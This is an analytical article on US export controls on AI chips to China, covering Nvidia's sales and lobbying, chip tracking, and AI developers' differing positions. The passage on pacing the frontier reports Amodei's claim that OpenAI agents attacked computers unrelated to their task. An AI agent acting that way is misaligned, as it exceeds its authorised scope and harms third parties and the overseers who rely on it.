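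On 3 December 2026, CBS News reported a more serious accusation. Citing four people familiar with the department's enforcement work, it said Lutnick, Kessler and other senior officials had held up dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips bound for China, and frustrated investigators had taken some cases to the FBI. One source put the number at 50 or 60 and said officials cut the cases back after meetings with Nvidia executives. Lutnick's spokesperson called the claims "completely false", and Lutnick called them made up, according to RadarOnline's *Howard Lutnick Fires Back at 'Nasty' Media Reports* (2026). The sources are anonymous and the department has not released the case files, so outsiders cannot yet check either account.

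Attorney General Todd Blanche has offered a milder defence of the delay. RadarOnline's *Todd Blanche Says He Would 'Never Investigate' Howard Lutnick* (2026) reports his saying on 6 December that Treasury had held one position and Commerce had taken its time to agree or disagree, which was "how good government works". Departments with different jobs do disagree, and the Act gives them several aims, but McGuire says Megaspeed kept buying chips while they disagreed. Lutnick has agreed to testify in public before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

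## Why do chipmakers want to sell to China?

Nvidia has more money at stake in the export controls than any other chip company, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that they are a mistake. He says China is one of the world's largest markets for AI chips, and that sales there help pay for the research that keeps American chips ahead. Chinese programmers who use Nvidia's chips also write software that runs best on them. If Washington bans the sales, he argues, Huawei gets both the money and the programmers, and can then compete with Nvidia in the rest of the world.

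Much of the evidence on this argument comes from Nvidia's own filings and investor calls, which show what it sold in China, how short of chips it is, and what it does with its profits.

### What Huang told the Senate, and what he used to say

Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, soon after he had briefly lost his job over the Megaspeed scandal. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) gave three principles. The first is that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. The second is that Americans should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. The third is that open models, which anyone can download and run, are important to America's freedom to innovate. He did not ask to sell anything to China, and he wrote that the government sets policy and Nvidia's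 responsibility is to comply.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang was blunter in late 2025. In October he said that the company's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95% to zero and that he could not imagine any policymaker thinking this was a good idea (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). The next month, after President Trump had reaffirmed the ban on Nvidia's best chips, Huang told the Financial Times that China "will win" the AI race. He cited lighter regulation and subsidised electricity, which is so cheap that Chinese companies can run less efficient domestic chips and still keep up, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip*.

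Selling China more chips would not change its regulation or its electricity prices. If Huang is right about cheap power, a ban hurts China less than officials hope, but the United States does not necessarily gain by selling.

In the spring of 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the policy had "largely backfired", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*. In May he told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei, as eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026) reports.

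The testimony is milder, but Huang's first two principles conflict whenever chips are scarce. Nvidia can sell a chip abroad, to help build the world's AI infrastructure on American technology, or at home, to add to America's own supply. Senator Jim Banks pointed out that Nvidia had lobbied against his bill to give American buyers first claim on AI chips. Huang, who had called the bill "detrimental" to the country, said he did not recall the comment.

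### What Nvidia earned in China before and after each rule

The early rules did not stop Nvidia's sales to China from growing. According to Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of its annual report, customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong bought $12.3 billion of its products in the year to January 2024 and $25.0 billion the following year. BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, late in the first of those years, but Nvidia responded with the H20, which fit just under the new limits. In the year to January 2026, when the government first blocked the H20, sales to these customers fell to $19.7 billion. Because Nvidia's sales elsewhere grew fast, China's share of its revenue fell more steeply, from 19% to 9%.

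These totals include gaming and workstation chips, most of which need no licence. They also depend on how Nvidia assigns revenue to countries. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) explains that during 2025 Nvidia began sorting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters instead of by billing address, which could mislead. In the quarter to July 2025, it billed $2.8 billion to China and $10.1 billion to Singapore, but it said that goods billed to Singapore were "almost always shipped elsewhere", according to Fortune (2025).

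Sales of data-centre chips to China show the effect of the rules more clearly:

| Quarter | US policy | Nvidia's sales of data-centre chips to China |
|---|---|---|
| February to April 2025 | H20 allowed until the April order | $4.6 billion |
| May to July 2025 | H20 blocked | None |
| August to October 2025 | H20 licences available | About $50 million |
| February to April 2026 | H200 licences available | None |
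| May to July 2026 | H200 licences available | Less than $0.9 billion |
| August to October 2026 | H200 licences available | $2.4 billion |

The April 2025 order also left Nvidia with H20s it could no longer sell to the customers it had made them for, and with supplier orders it could not cancel. It took a $4.5 billion charge against its profit. The next quarter, it sold about $650 million of the chips to a customer outside China, according to AlphaStreet's transcript of its August 2025 investor call.

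When the US government offered licences again that August, Chinese buyers did not come back. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition for the lack of orders, according to VectorShift's summary of the November 2025 call. In its May 2026 quarterly report, Nvidia said it had earned nothing from its H200 licences and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

Nvidia did then deliver some H200s to China. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, finance chief Colette Kress said that they had made up less than 1% of the quarter's $89 billion in data-centre revenue. They brought in $2.4 billion in the next quarter, about 2% of Nvidia's total revenue. On 17 November, the day after BIS released its rule on remote access, Kress said that Nvidia was no longer shipping them and that its forecasts included none. She did not say why, according to *Nvidia stops shipping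 Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026). (Hopper is the generation that includes the H100, H20 and H200.) Nvidia had also asked to sell Blackwell chips to China, but the administration had not approved it.

Huang has estimated that China could buy $50 billion of AI chips a year, an amount equal to nearly a quarter of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026. Nvidia forecasts revenue of about $424 billion for the year to January 2027, and $50 billion would be about 12% of that. China is still a large market, but Nvidia expects to nearly double its revenue without it.

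### Does a sale to China add revenue when every chip has a buyer?

An extra customer brings extra revenue when a factory has spare capacity, but Nvidia has none. Kress said in August 2026 that customers' plans pointed to sales doubling in the next fiscal year, but that Nvidia could only make enough for about 70% growth. She expected the shortage to last at least until January 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that by October Nvidia had promised suppliers $390 billion for future parts and factory capacity, and that long-term memory contracts accounted for most of the latest increase.

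In a shortage like this, a chip for China uses parts that Nvidia could use for another customer. The H200 and the Blackwell chips need the same kind of memory (HBM) and come from closely related production lines at TSMC. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM, and a B200, the basic Blackwell data-centre chip, uses eight. The 75,000 H200s that Alibaba may buy would take 450,000 stacks, enough for about 56,000 B200s. By the score BIS uses, those B200s would have about 1.7 times as much computing power as the H200s. If memory is what limits Nvidia's output, its other customers would lose more computing power than Alibaba would gain.

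The other customers would probably be American. In the quarter to April 2026, buyers headquartered in the United States provided 78% of Nvidia's revenue, up from 58% a year earlier. Some of them buy for clients abroad, so the share of chips that Americans use may be lower.

The H200 shipments to China also lowered Nvidia's profit margin, according to Kress, and Nvidia has warned investors that it may not be able to pass the 25% tariff on to Chinese customers. It therefore has little immediate profit to gain by diverting scarce parts to China.

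The objection is weaker for chips that already exist and have no other buyers. Most of the H20s that Nvidia wrote down in 2025 were in this position, so selling them to China would have added revenue without taking anything from American customers. By February 2026, Nvidia had already shifted production away from the H200, and further H200 sales would have required either leftover stock or new production. The January rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, but this is hard to check because a customer waiting for Blackwells cannot tell whether memory went into H200s instead.

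Nvidia can answer that it may have chips to spare by 2028, and that Chinese companies may not return if they have spent three years building on Huawei's products. This argument is reasonable, but it concerns Nvidia's position in several years and does not make the sales profitable now.

### Does Chinese revenue pay for research?

Chipmakers have to spend heavily on a new generation of chips before they can sell it, so losing a big market could slow development of the next one. In August 2025, Kress made the broader claim that every licensed sale would benefit the US economy, according to Fortune.

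Nvidia does not appear to be short of research money. In the quarter to April 2026 it sold no data-centre chips to China, but it spent $6.3 billion on research and development, 58% more than a year before, and $20.2 billion on buying back its own shares. It returned another $26 billion to shareholders through buybacks and dividends in the next quarter, and $28.1 billion in the one after, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

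The $4.6 billion that Nvidia made from Chinese data-centre sales in early 2025 would have covered nearly 75% of a quarterly research budget at the 2026 level, so a link between Chinese sales and research spending was plausible when Nvidia was smaller. Losing those sales might still affect research at a smaller company such as AMD, which spends more than a fifth of its revenue on research, compared with about 8% at Nvidia in the quarter to April 2026.

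### Do Nvidia's sales keep Chinese programmers on its software?

Huang has pressed this part of the argument hardest. Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, a set of programming tools and ready-made software that the company has developed since 2006. Engineers who train models usually use software that other people have already tuned for CUDA, rather than writing instructions for the chip directly. CUDA works only on Nvidia's chips. As more programmers use it, more software is written for it, which attracts more programmers. A company that switches to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retune its own code, and some of the tools it relied on may not exist for those chips.

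In April 2026 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek released a model that ran best on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek publishes its models, so companies in other countries can download them. If the models run faster or more cheaply on Huawei's chips, these companies have a reason to buy them, even in countries where Nvidia can sell freely. According to *Jensen Huang Makes the Case for Selling Chips to China* (2026), he said China makes up about 40% of the world's technology industry and compared the danger to what happened to American telecom equipment exports after Huawei's rise.

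Patel objected that a model such as DeepSeek's can run on any company's chips. This is true, but developers can tune a model for one kind of chip, and a company that runs it for millions of users will notice a 20% difference in cost. Patel also argued that Tesla's cars and Apple's iPhones had not locked Chinese buyers into American products. The comparison is imperfect, because a driver can switch brands without rewriting any software. Huang called the assumption that America would lose the market anyway a "losing mindset", according to *Jensen Huang Fires Back on China Chip Ban* (2026).

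The telecom comparison is weak support for Huang's argument. American equipment makers such as Lucent could sell to China during most of the years in which Huawei, with its government's support, overtook them. That history gives little reason to think that selling chips in China would hold Huawei back, though it may be a reason for Americans to fear the company.

By August 2026, Nvidia had not sold large numbers of data-centre chips to China for more than a year, but its software still had a strong position among Chinese developers. On the August call, Kress listed the Chinese model families DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax among those running on Nvidia's chips. Huang said that nearly all open models ran on them and that most AI models had been built on them. He had good reason to reassure investors, and models that run on Nvidia's chips may also run on Huawei's. But in May the company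 had told investors that its exclusion from China had helped competitors build larger groups of developers to challenge it worldwide. Both statements can be true if Chinese developers write for both Nvidia's chips and its competitors', but then the damage is slower and smaller than Huang's warnings imply.

One reason Chinese developers stayed on CUDA is that they could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia and elsewhere. A programmer in Beijing who rents a Blackwell writes the same code as one who owns the chip. If the United States mainly wanted to keep Chinese developers on American software, renting would be a convenient way to do it, because the chips stay outside China and a government can cut off access later. The November 2026 rule blocks most large-scale renting. Nvidia had warned in May that a bill to stop Chinese companies from renting chips could hurt its business, but on 30 November it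 said it would support legislation to authorise the new rule.

### Would Beijing have backed Huawei anyway?

Huang has mostly blamed Washington in public for Nvidia's losses in China, but Nvidia also blamed Beijing in its May 2026 report. It wrote that the Chinese government had encouraged customers to buy from local competitors and discouraged them from buying Nvidia's data-centre products, including chips designed to comply with US rules. A Chinese agency had also endorsed energy-efficiency standards for data-centre chips, and Nvidia feared these could exclude its products even if Washington allowed their export.

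China approved Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, on condition that Nvidia treat Chinese customers fairly. In September 2025 China's competition authority made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken this condition by selling China weaker chips, which US law required it to do.

The sales figures make it fairly easy to tell the two governments' effects apart. Washington caused sales to drop from $4.6 billion to nothing in spring 2025. After Washington offered licences in August, the obstacle was mostly on the Chinese side, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the next quarter. The Decoder reports that officials at China's industry ministry believed domestic chips could replace Nvidia's for running models, as opposed to training them, and informally told big technology companies to use them.

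As Jake Sullivan argues, China wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. But years of subsidies had not persuaded most Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. By Huang's figure, Nvidia had 95% of the market before the controls. Private companies had no commercial reason to choose slower chips with less software until Washington made the supply of Nvidia's better ones unreliable. Beijing would probably have supported Huawei anyway, but the controls brought Huawei customers that subsidies alone had not.

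Lifting the controls would not necessarily win Chinese companies back. They have seen Washington allow the H20, ban it and allow it again within five months, so even an executive who prefers Nvidia has reason to keep Huawei as a second supplier. Nvidia wrote that it could not make a competitive data-centre chip that both governments would approve.

The argument for selling chips to compete with Huawei has a weakness, because a chip powerful enough to take many of Huawei's customers also gives Chinese developers more computing power. The Decoder cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell designed for China, would have been more than twice as powerful as Huawei's best chip. Chinese companies would have wanted it for training large models, and the White House blocked it in November 2025 largely because it could be used that way.

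### Where AMD and the industry association differ from Nvidia

AMD also wants to sell older or reduced-performance chips to China, and it accepted the same 15% payment and later the same 25% tariff. Like Nvidia, it lost money when the April 2025 order blocked its chip for the Chinese market, the MI308, which is similar to the H20. It took a charge of about $800 million. After the government allowed sales again, AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, while Nvidia had sold only about $50 million of H20s there from August to October.

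AMD's interests differ from Nvidia's on software. AMD's programming tools, called ROCm, compete with Nvidia's CUDA, so AMD gains nothing if Chinese programmers stay loyal to Nvidia. A company that has already moved its code off CUDA is easier for AMD to win as a customer. AMD can argue for keeping China on American chips, but Huang's narrower argument for keeping it on Nvidia's software also helps Nvidia compete against AMD.

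The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) also represents companies that make memory and ordinary chips for cars and appliances. Like Nvidia, it has argued that broad controls push customers to foreign suppliers. When BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, SIA warned that controls by the United States alone could harm American companies without improving security, and asked the government to coordinate more closely with allies.

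Coordinating export controls with allies would help American companies whose main rivals are in Japan, South Korea or Europe, since those rivals would face the same limits. It would do much less for Nvidia's sales in China, where its main competitor is Chinese and no allied government can restrain it. Nvidia wants Washington to allow more sales, while the SIA can also support strict controls if they are narrow and other countries share them.

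Nearly the whole industry opposed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have limited exports to most of the world. The SIA complained that the outgoing administration had rushed it out without consulting companies. Jason Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, said the rule threatened to "fragment global supply chains". Nvidia's Ned Finkle said it would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security", according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Much of this opposition concerned sales to friendly countries, where the case for selling is stronger because no government is trying to push Nvidia out.

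### The dispute over tracking chips

Companies that want to export more chips have to persuade officials that the chips will stay where they are sent. The Chip Security Act, now before Congress, would require advanced chips sent abroad to have some means of verifying their location. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had said that such tracking was untested and possibly technically infeasible, according to Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland. Nvidia also warned in its May 2026 report that built-in features for tracking or disabling chips could create security weaknesses and put off customers. There was some evidence that customers might be put off, because China's government publicly questioned whether Nvidia's H20 chip had a backdoor after American lawmakers proposed such features.

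Locating a chip does not require the ability to disable it remotely. The basic method measures how long a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends a short message to the chip, which signs its answer with a secret key stored in its hardware so that another machine cannot answer in its place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer returns within 5 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore and could not answer a server there in less than 26 milliseconds.

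The claim that this might be infeasible is weak. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report that researchers had already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100. They cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. By comparison, Nvidia's revenue was about $1.3 billion a day in the quarter to October 2026. "Untested" was fairer, because no one had tried the method on millions of chips whose owners wanted to cheat.

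Avellar and Grunewald also list several ways to cheat. An operator can delay a chip's responses to hide its location, although without any fast responses the system cannot confirm that the chip is in the right place. Very fast private lines can make a distant chip seem closer if the system assumes ordinary internet speeds. An attacker who takes over the trusted servers can fake the measurements. The method also cannot track chips in a lorry or warehouse, because it only works once a chip is installed and connected to a network.

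People can fool inspectors too. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men replaced equipment already sent to China with non-working copies bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. The non-working copies could not have passed an electronic check that required a signed response from the server.

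Nvidia meanwhile developed its own tracking software, which data-centre operators install on their servers. The tool, introduced in December 2025 and now called Fleet Intelligence, sends data on the chips' condition and location to Nvidia's cloud service, but it cannot switch the chips off. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

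Nvidia then made enrolment compulsory in stages. In November 2026 it began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, which gives them better access to scarce chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, the day before Huang was due to answer questions in Congress, it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. When BIS checks, they must be able to prove what chips they have and where. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery.

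TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips but that Nvidia has not announced penalties for refusing to use it. By comparison, Amazon alone agreed in August 2026 to install another 2 million Nvidia chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia has not given a deadline or explained how it will verify locations during the checks. The software can cryptographically confirm that Blackwell and Rubin chips are genuine, but not yet Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200.

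Three days after the announcement, Huang told senators that smuggling is "too complex" for any company to stop alone. In November 2025 he had told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Nvidia is right that it needs help, because it often sells through server makers and resellers and does not control the chips afterwards. But during a shortage it still has considerable influence over cloud companies, because it can refuse to sell them the next generation of chips.

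Even perfect tracking would not reveal who is using a chip. A server in Malaysia can pass every location check while a company in Shenzhen rents all of its computing power. Nvidia has promised to apply the November rule on remote access worldwide, but doing so will depend on what cloud companies know about their customers and are willing to tell Nvidia.

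## Why do frontier AI developers disagree about the controls?

Companies that train the most capable AI models need hundreds of thousands of chips, so Nvidia's sales to China can leave them with less computing power. That gives all of them a reason to support the controls, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has campaigned for stricter ones far more consistently than the others. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, doubted the controls in 2025 but told lawmakers in November 2026 that it supported tightening them. Google and Microsoft rent out computing power around the world, and they have objected most clearly to limits on exports to friendly countries.

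### Anthropic's argument about compute

To build a leading model, a developer needs skilled researchers, data, good methods and compute. A government can restrict compute by stopping exports of chips, which are physical goods made in a handful of factories. It cannot easily stop methods from spreading, because researchers publish papers and change jobs, and it cannot stop another country from collecting data. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* applies this reasoning to China, which has plenty of data, manufacturing capacity and trained people but not enough advanced chips.

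Anthropic bases its case on that difference. Tarun Chhabra, one of its executives, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December 2025 that chips and the tools to make them were the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). In a later essay on what the rivalry could look like in 2028, Anthropic went further and called compute the most important ingredient of frontier models.

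DeepSeek put the argument to its first big test in January 2025, when it came close to the best American models at a lower cost. If Chinese engineers could get the same results with fewer chips, restricting chips would achieve little. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that training had been getting cheaper for years and companies spent the savings on training better models, so an efficient developer still wants more chips. He expected that building a system smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips. He argued that both countries would have such systems if China could get that many chips, and that otherwise only the United States and its allies would, at least for a while.

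By this yardstick the licences for nearly 880,000 chips were a serious matter, although far fewer reached Chinese buyers.

Anthropic wrote in *Securing America's Compute Advantage*, its 2025 statement on the AI Diffusion Rule, that the chip restrictions forced DeepSeek to use two to four times as much power for similar results. That handicap matters less if Jensen Huang is right that cheap electricity lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips. American Action Forum interprets DeepSeek differently, concluding that clever engineering can make up for missing compute and that the controls can slow China but not stop it. Amodei's argument still holds in that case, because it only requires the controls to delay China.

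### How a lead would buy time for safety

Before Amodei argued for staying ahead of China, he had warned for years about the dangers of an AI race. In early 2025 Jordan Schneider, who hosts the podcast ChinaTalk, asked him how he reconciled the two positions. Amodei answered that they "aren't really opposed". He argued that if the United States and China are level, neither can stop to check its models without falling behind, but that with a two-year lead the United States could spend six months on safety and still be ahead.

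In 2026 Amodei began to argue that developers should use this time. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI systems had started to do much of the work of building their successors, and that a group of OpenAI agents had that summer attacked computers unrelated to their task. He thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger, provided developers used it to make models safer. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

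At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed rules for this slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. One of his rules would have companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Anthropic's essay on 2028 discusses an American lead of 12 to 24 months. If American companies built two generations of models a year and waited 60 to 90 days on each, they would lose four to six months annually. Even if Chinese developers did not slow down at all, a 12-month lead would last two to three years, and a six-month lead would last half as long. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the older model during each wait.

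Amodei wants to keep the lead over China from shrinking as companies slow down. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he used his November essay to call on the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off remote access from China to data centres. He also wants better protection for model weights and secret methods, and action against distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one). He asked Congress to put three chip bills into the annual defence act.

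Critics object that Amodei's plan slows the United States down while trying to widen its lead. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the plan with a mathematical model of a two-country race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risks. The outcome depends on the gap between the countries, the advantage the winner would gain, how sure the countries are that this advantage exists, and the harm from losing control of AI. In some cases both countries pause or both race. In the case closest to Amodei's plan, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. In the model, this ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when its chip supply is cut.

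That is a good reason to talk to Beijing about the risks, which Amodei also favours, but chip controls still help. A laggard with fewer chips catches up more slowly, so the leader can pause for longer before losing its lead. Controls are also easier to verify than a treaty, because Washington can count chips at the border, but no one can tell from outside a data centre whether it is training a stronger model.

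Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions the goal of an American lead in AI. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he shows it. He argues that a small advantage in models would not obviously lead to military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy, alliances and logistics. Bauschard also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume that the United States could control an AI powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant. The last question is hard for Amodei because he himself warns about losing control of AI.

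A lead over China also doesn't remove competition among US companies. Anthropic could be two years ahead of every Chinese company and still lose customers to OpenAI if it waited three months and OpenAI did not, which is why Amodei wants the law to require the waiting period. Chip controls could help him indirectly, because President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter AI rules, and a secure lead would weaken that argument.

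Some evidence suggests that developers use spare time for safety, but the delays so far have been short. Anthropic postponed the start of training its next big model from November 2026 to January, by at least six weeks, to protect its weights better and improve the model's behaviour. It also plans to try a 14-day wait before using a new model for research, far less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that OpenAI also disclosed a pause in training its most capable models in September.

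### Amodei's meetings in Congress

Amodei had taken his case to lawmakers well before these essays. On 20 January 2026, a week after BIS eased the H200 rule, he called the sales "crazy" in a Davos interview and said they were "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026). The comparison goes too far, since most H200s would run chatbots and advertising systems, but it shows how strongly he rejects the idea that older chips are safe to sell.

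In February Amodei met Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee and then, privately, Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* reports that on the same day Warren announced a bill with Republican Jim Banks that would give Congress some power to block chip sales to adversaries. She said she and Amodei had discussed AI safety and keeping advanced chips in the United States. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said Amodei and Huang disagreed about sales to China but shared the goal of American leadership in AI.

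Rounds was right that Huang and Amodei both talk about American leadership. Huang means that the whole world, including Chinese companies, should use American chips. Amodei means that American companies should have better models than Chinese ones, and every good chip in China works against that goal.

### OpenAI's changing position

OpenAI has taken several positions in little more than a year. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, doubted that export controls could hold China back. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that export controls alone won't hold back* quotes him as saying that the contest had many layers, including research, products and the capacity to run models, and that China could probably build that capacity faster. In May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company would support a US-led international AI body that included China,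 according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

Congressional aides and lobbyists told Politico that OpenAI had stopped pushing for chip controls, as Stan (2026) reported on 20 October in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*. OpenAI replied that effective controls were still part of its strategy. Three weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the company had privately told lawmakers it backed tighter restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment.

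OpenAI's public argument now resembles Amodei's. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*, describes an OpenAI policy paper on building data centres. In it, OpenAI argues that an American advantage in chips lets developers set a responsible pace and gives allied governments more time to write safety standards. The company also asks for more data centres in the United States, which would also help its business.

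OpenAI has reasons both to support and to oppose the controls. It needs enormous numbers of chips, and it competes with Chinese developers who offer similar models for less. But Nvidia is its most important supplier and an investor, and OpenAI has backed a large data-centre project in the United Arab Emirates that depends on the US government allowing chip exports there. Publicly supporting a ban on chip sales to China could annoy Nvidia and gain OpenAI little, since Anthropic was already lobbying for one.

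It is unclear why OpenAI changed its mind. It had been considering the measures for months, so the change may have been coming anyway. The change also came two weeks after the Megaspeed scandal broke, when supporting Nvidia's side had become much less attractive.

### Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

Google and Amazon design their own AI chips. Nvidia's chips provided 67% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, Google's 18% and Amazon's 11%, according to Stanford University figures cited by American Action Forum. Google and Amazon compete with Nvidia for memory and factory space, so a ban on Nvidia's sales to China does not hurt them and may make their own chips easier to produce.

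Limits on chip exports to the rest of the world do cost them money. Both run data centres in countries such as Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil and rent them to local and foreign customers. Google told the White House in March 2025 that it supported the AI Diffusion Rule's security goals but that the rule placed a disproportionate burden on American cloud companies. The November 2026 rules are easier on both companies because they exempt American companies from the new country licence.

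Microsoft became more vocal in its objections to the Diffusion Rule. Its president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that the rule put friends of the United States, such as Switzerland and Poland, in the second tier and would drive customers there towards Chinese suppliers. The following month, Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* contrasted Anthropic's support for stronger controls with the stance of Microsoft and Nvidia.

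Nvidia wants to sell to China, while Microsoft wants to build data centres in friendly countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft had publicly backed Senator Banks's "first claim" bill, which Nvidia opposed, and that Amazon's cloud staff had privately told Senate aides they supported it. Supporting the bill made sense for Microsoft and Amazon because they could not get enough chips.

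Meta and xAI have been less prominent in this argument, and their interests are mixed. Both buy large numbers of Nvidia chips. ByteDance, which BIS allowed to buy H200s, owns TikTok, a direct rival of Meta's Instagram. Meta would gain if ByteDance had less computing power, but Meta also earned about $18 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024 and could lose from a quarrel with Beijing. Elon Musk, who controls xAI (now SpaceXAI), also runs Tesla, which has a large factory in Shanghai.

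Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction of Amodei's September essay. In late November, Hassabis supported a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). These statements concern the pace and regulation of AI, and someone who agrees with Amodei on both can still favour selling chips to China.

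### Do developers want rules that protect themselves?

David Sacks attributes Amodei's proposals to self-interest. In September 2026 he told AI companies to slow down on their own if they wanted to, and to stop asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). When Amodei published his second essay, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He argued that big companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits and risk assessments, while businesses with many small custom models cannot.

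Nvidia had made a similar accusation earlier. After Anthropic's 2025 statement on the Diffusion Rule described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps, an Nvidia spokesperson dismissed the stories and told CNBC that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI".

Sacks's point about fixed costs is a fair objection to safety rules but not to chip controls. An American start-up pays nothing when Nvidia loses a sale in China, and it may even find chips easier to get. A better version of the charge is that developers want protection from Chinese competitors. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, so a ban on chip sales to China costs it no revenue there. The ban also weakens companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose cheap models compete with Claude elsewhere, and leaves more memory and factory capacity for the chips Anthropic uses.

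Anthropic also has commercial interests to protect. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to go public while telling investors of a possible $30 trillion market. He does not think the industry should regulate itself, whatever Amodei's motives.

Since Anthropic's convictions and interests both favour strict controls, its support for them proves little about its motives. Its behaviour when a policy hurts its interests is better evidence. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies worldwide that are majority-owned from China and other restricted places, and Chhabra told senators that no other frontier developer had done this. Amodei attacked the H200 sales two months after Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. He also wants to cut off Chinese customers from foreign data centres,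 which would lose money for Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's main investors and suppliers. He has held the same view since January 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller and further from the lead.

Anthropic may recover some of what it gives up. Amodei writes that many people join the company because of its responsible practices, so making a sacrifice can help it recruit. He has also favored looser limits on compute for his own company than for Chinese ones. In September he considered limiting how much compute American developers could use for research into stronger models. By November, Parekh reports, he preferred to block models that become too capable without matching safeguards. Amodei's reason is sensible, because this rewards a company for making its models safer. But it also leaves Anthropic free to buy as many chips as it can while the controls limit China's purchases.

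If China agreed to slow its AI development and let outsiders verify it, a developer that mainly wanted time for safety should be willing to relax the controls in return, while one that mainly wanted weaker competitors would find reasons to keep them. Amodei proposes to seek an agreement with China while keeping the controls, so he has not had to make that choice.

### When the controls reached Anthropic's own models

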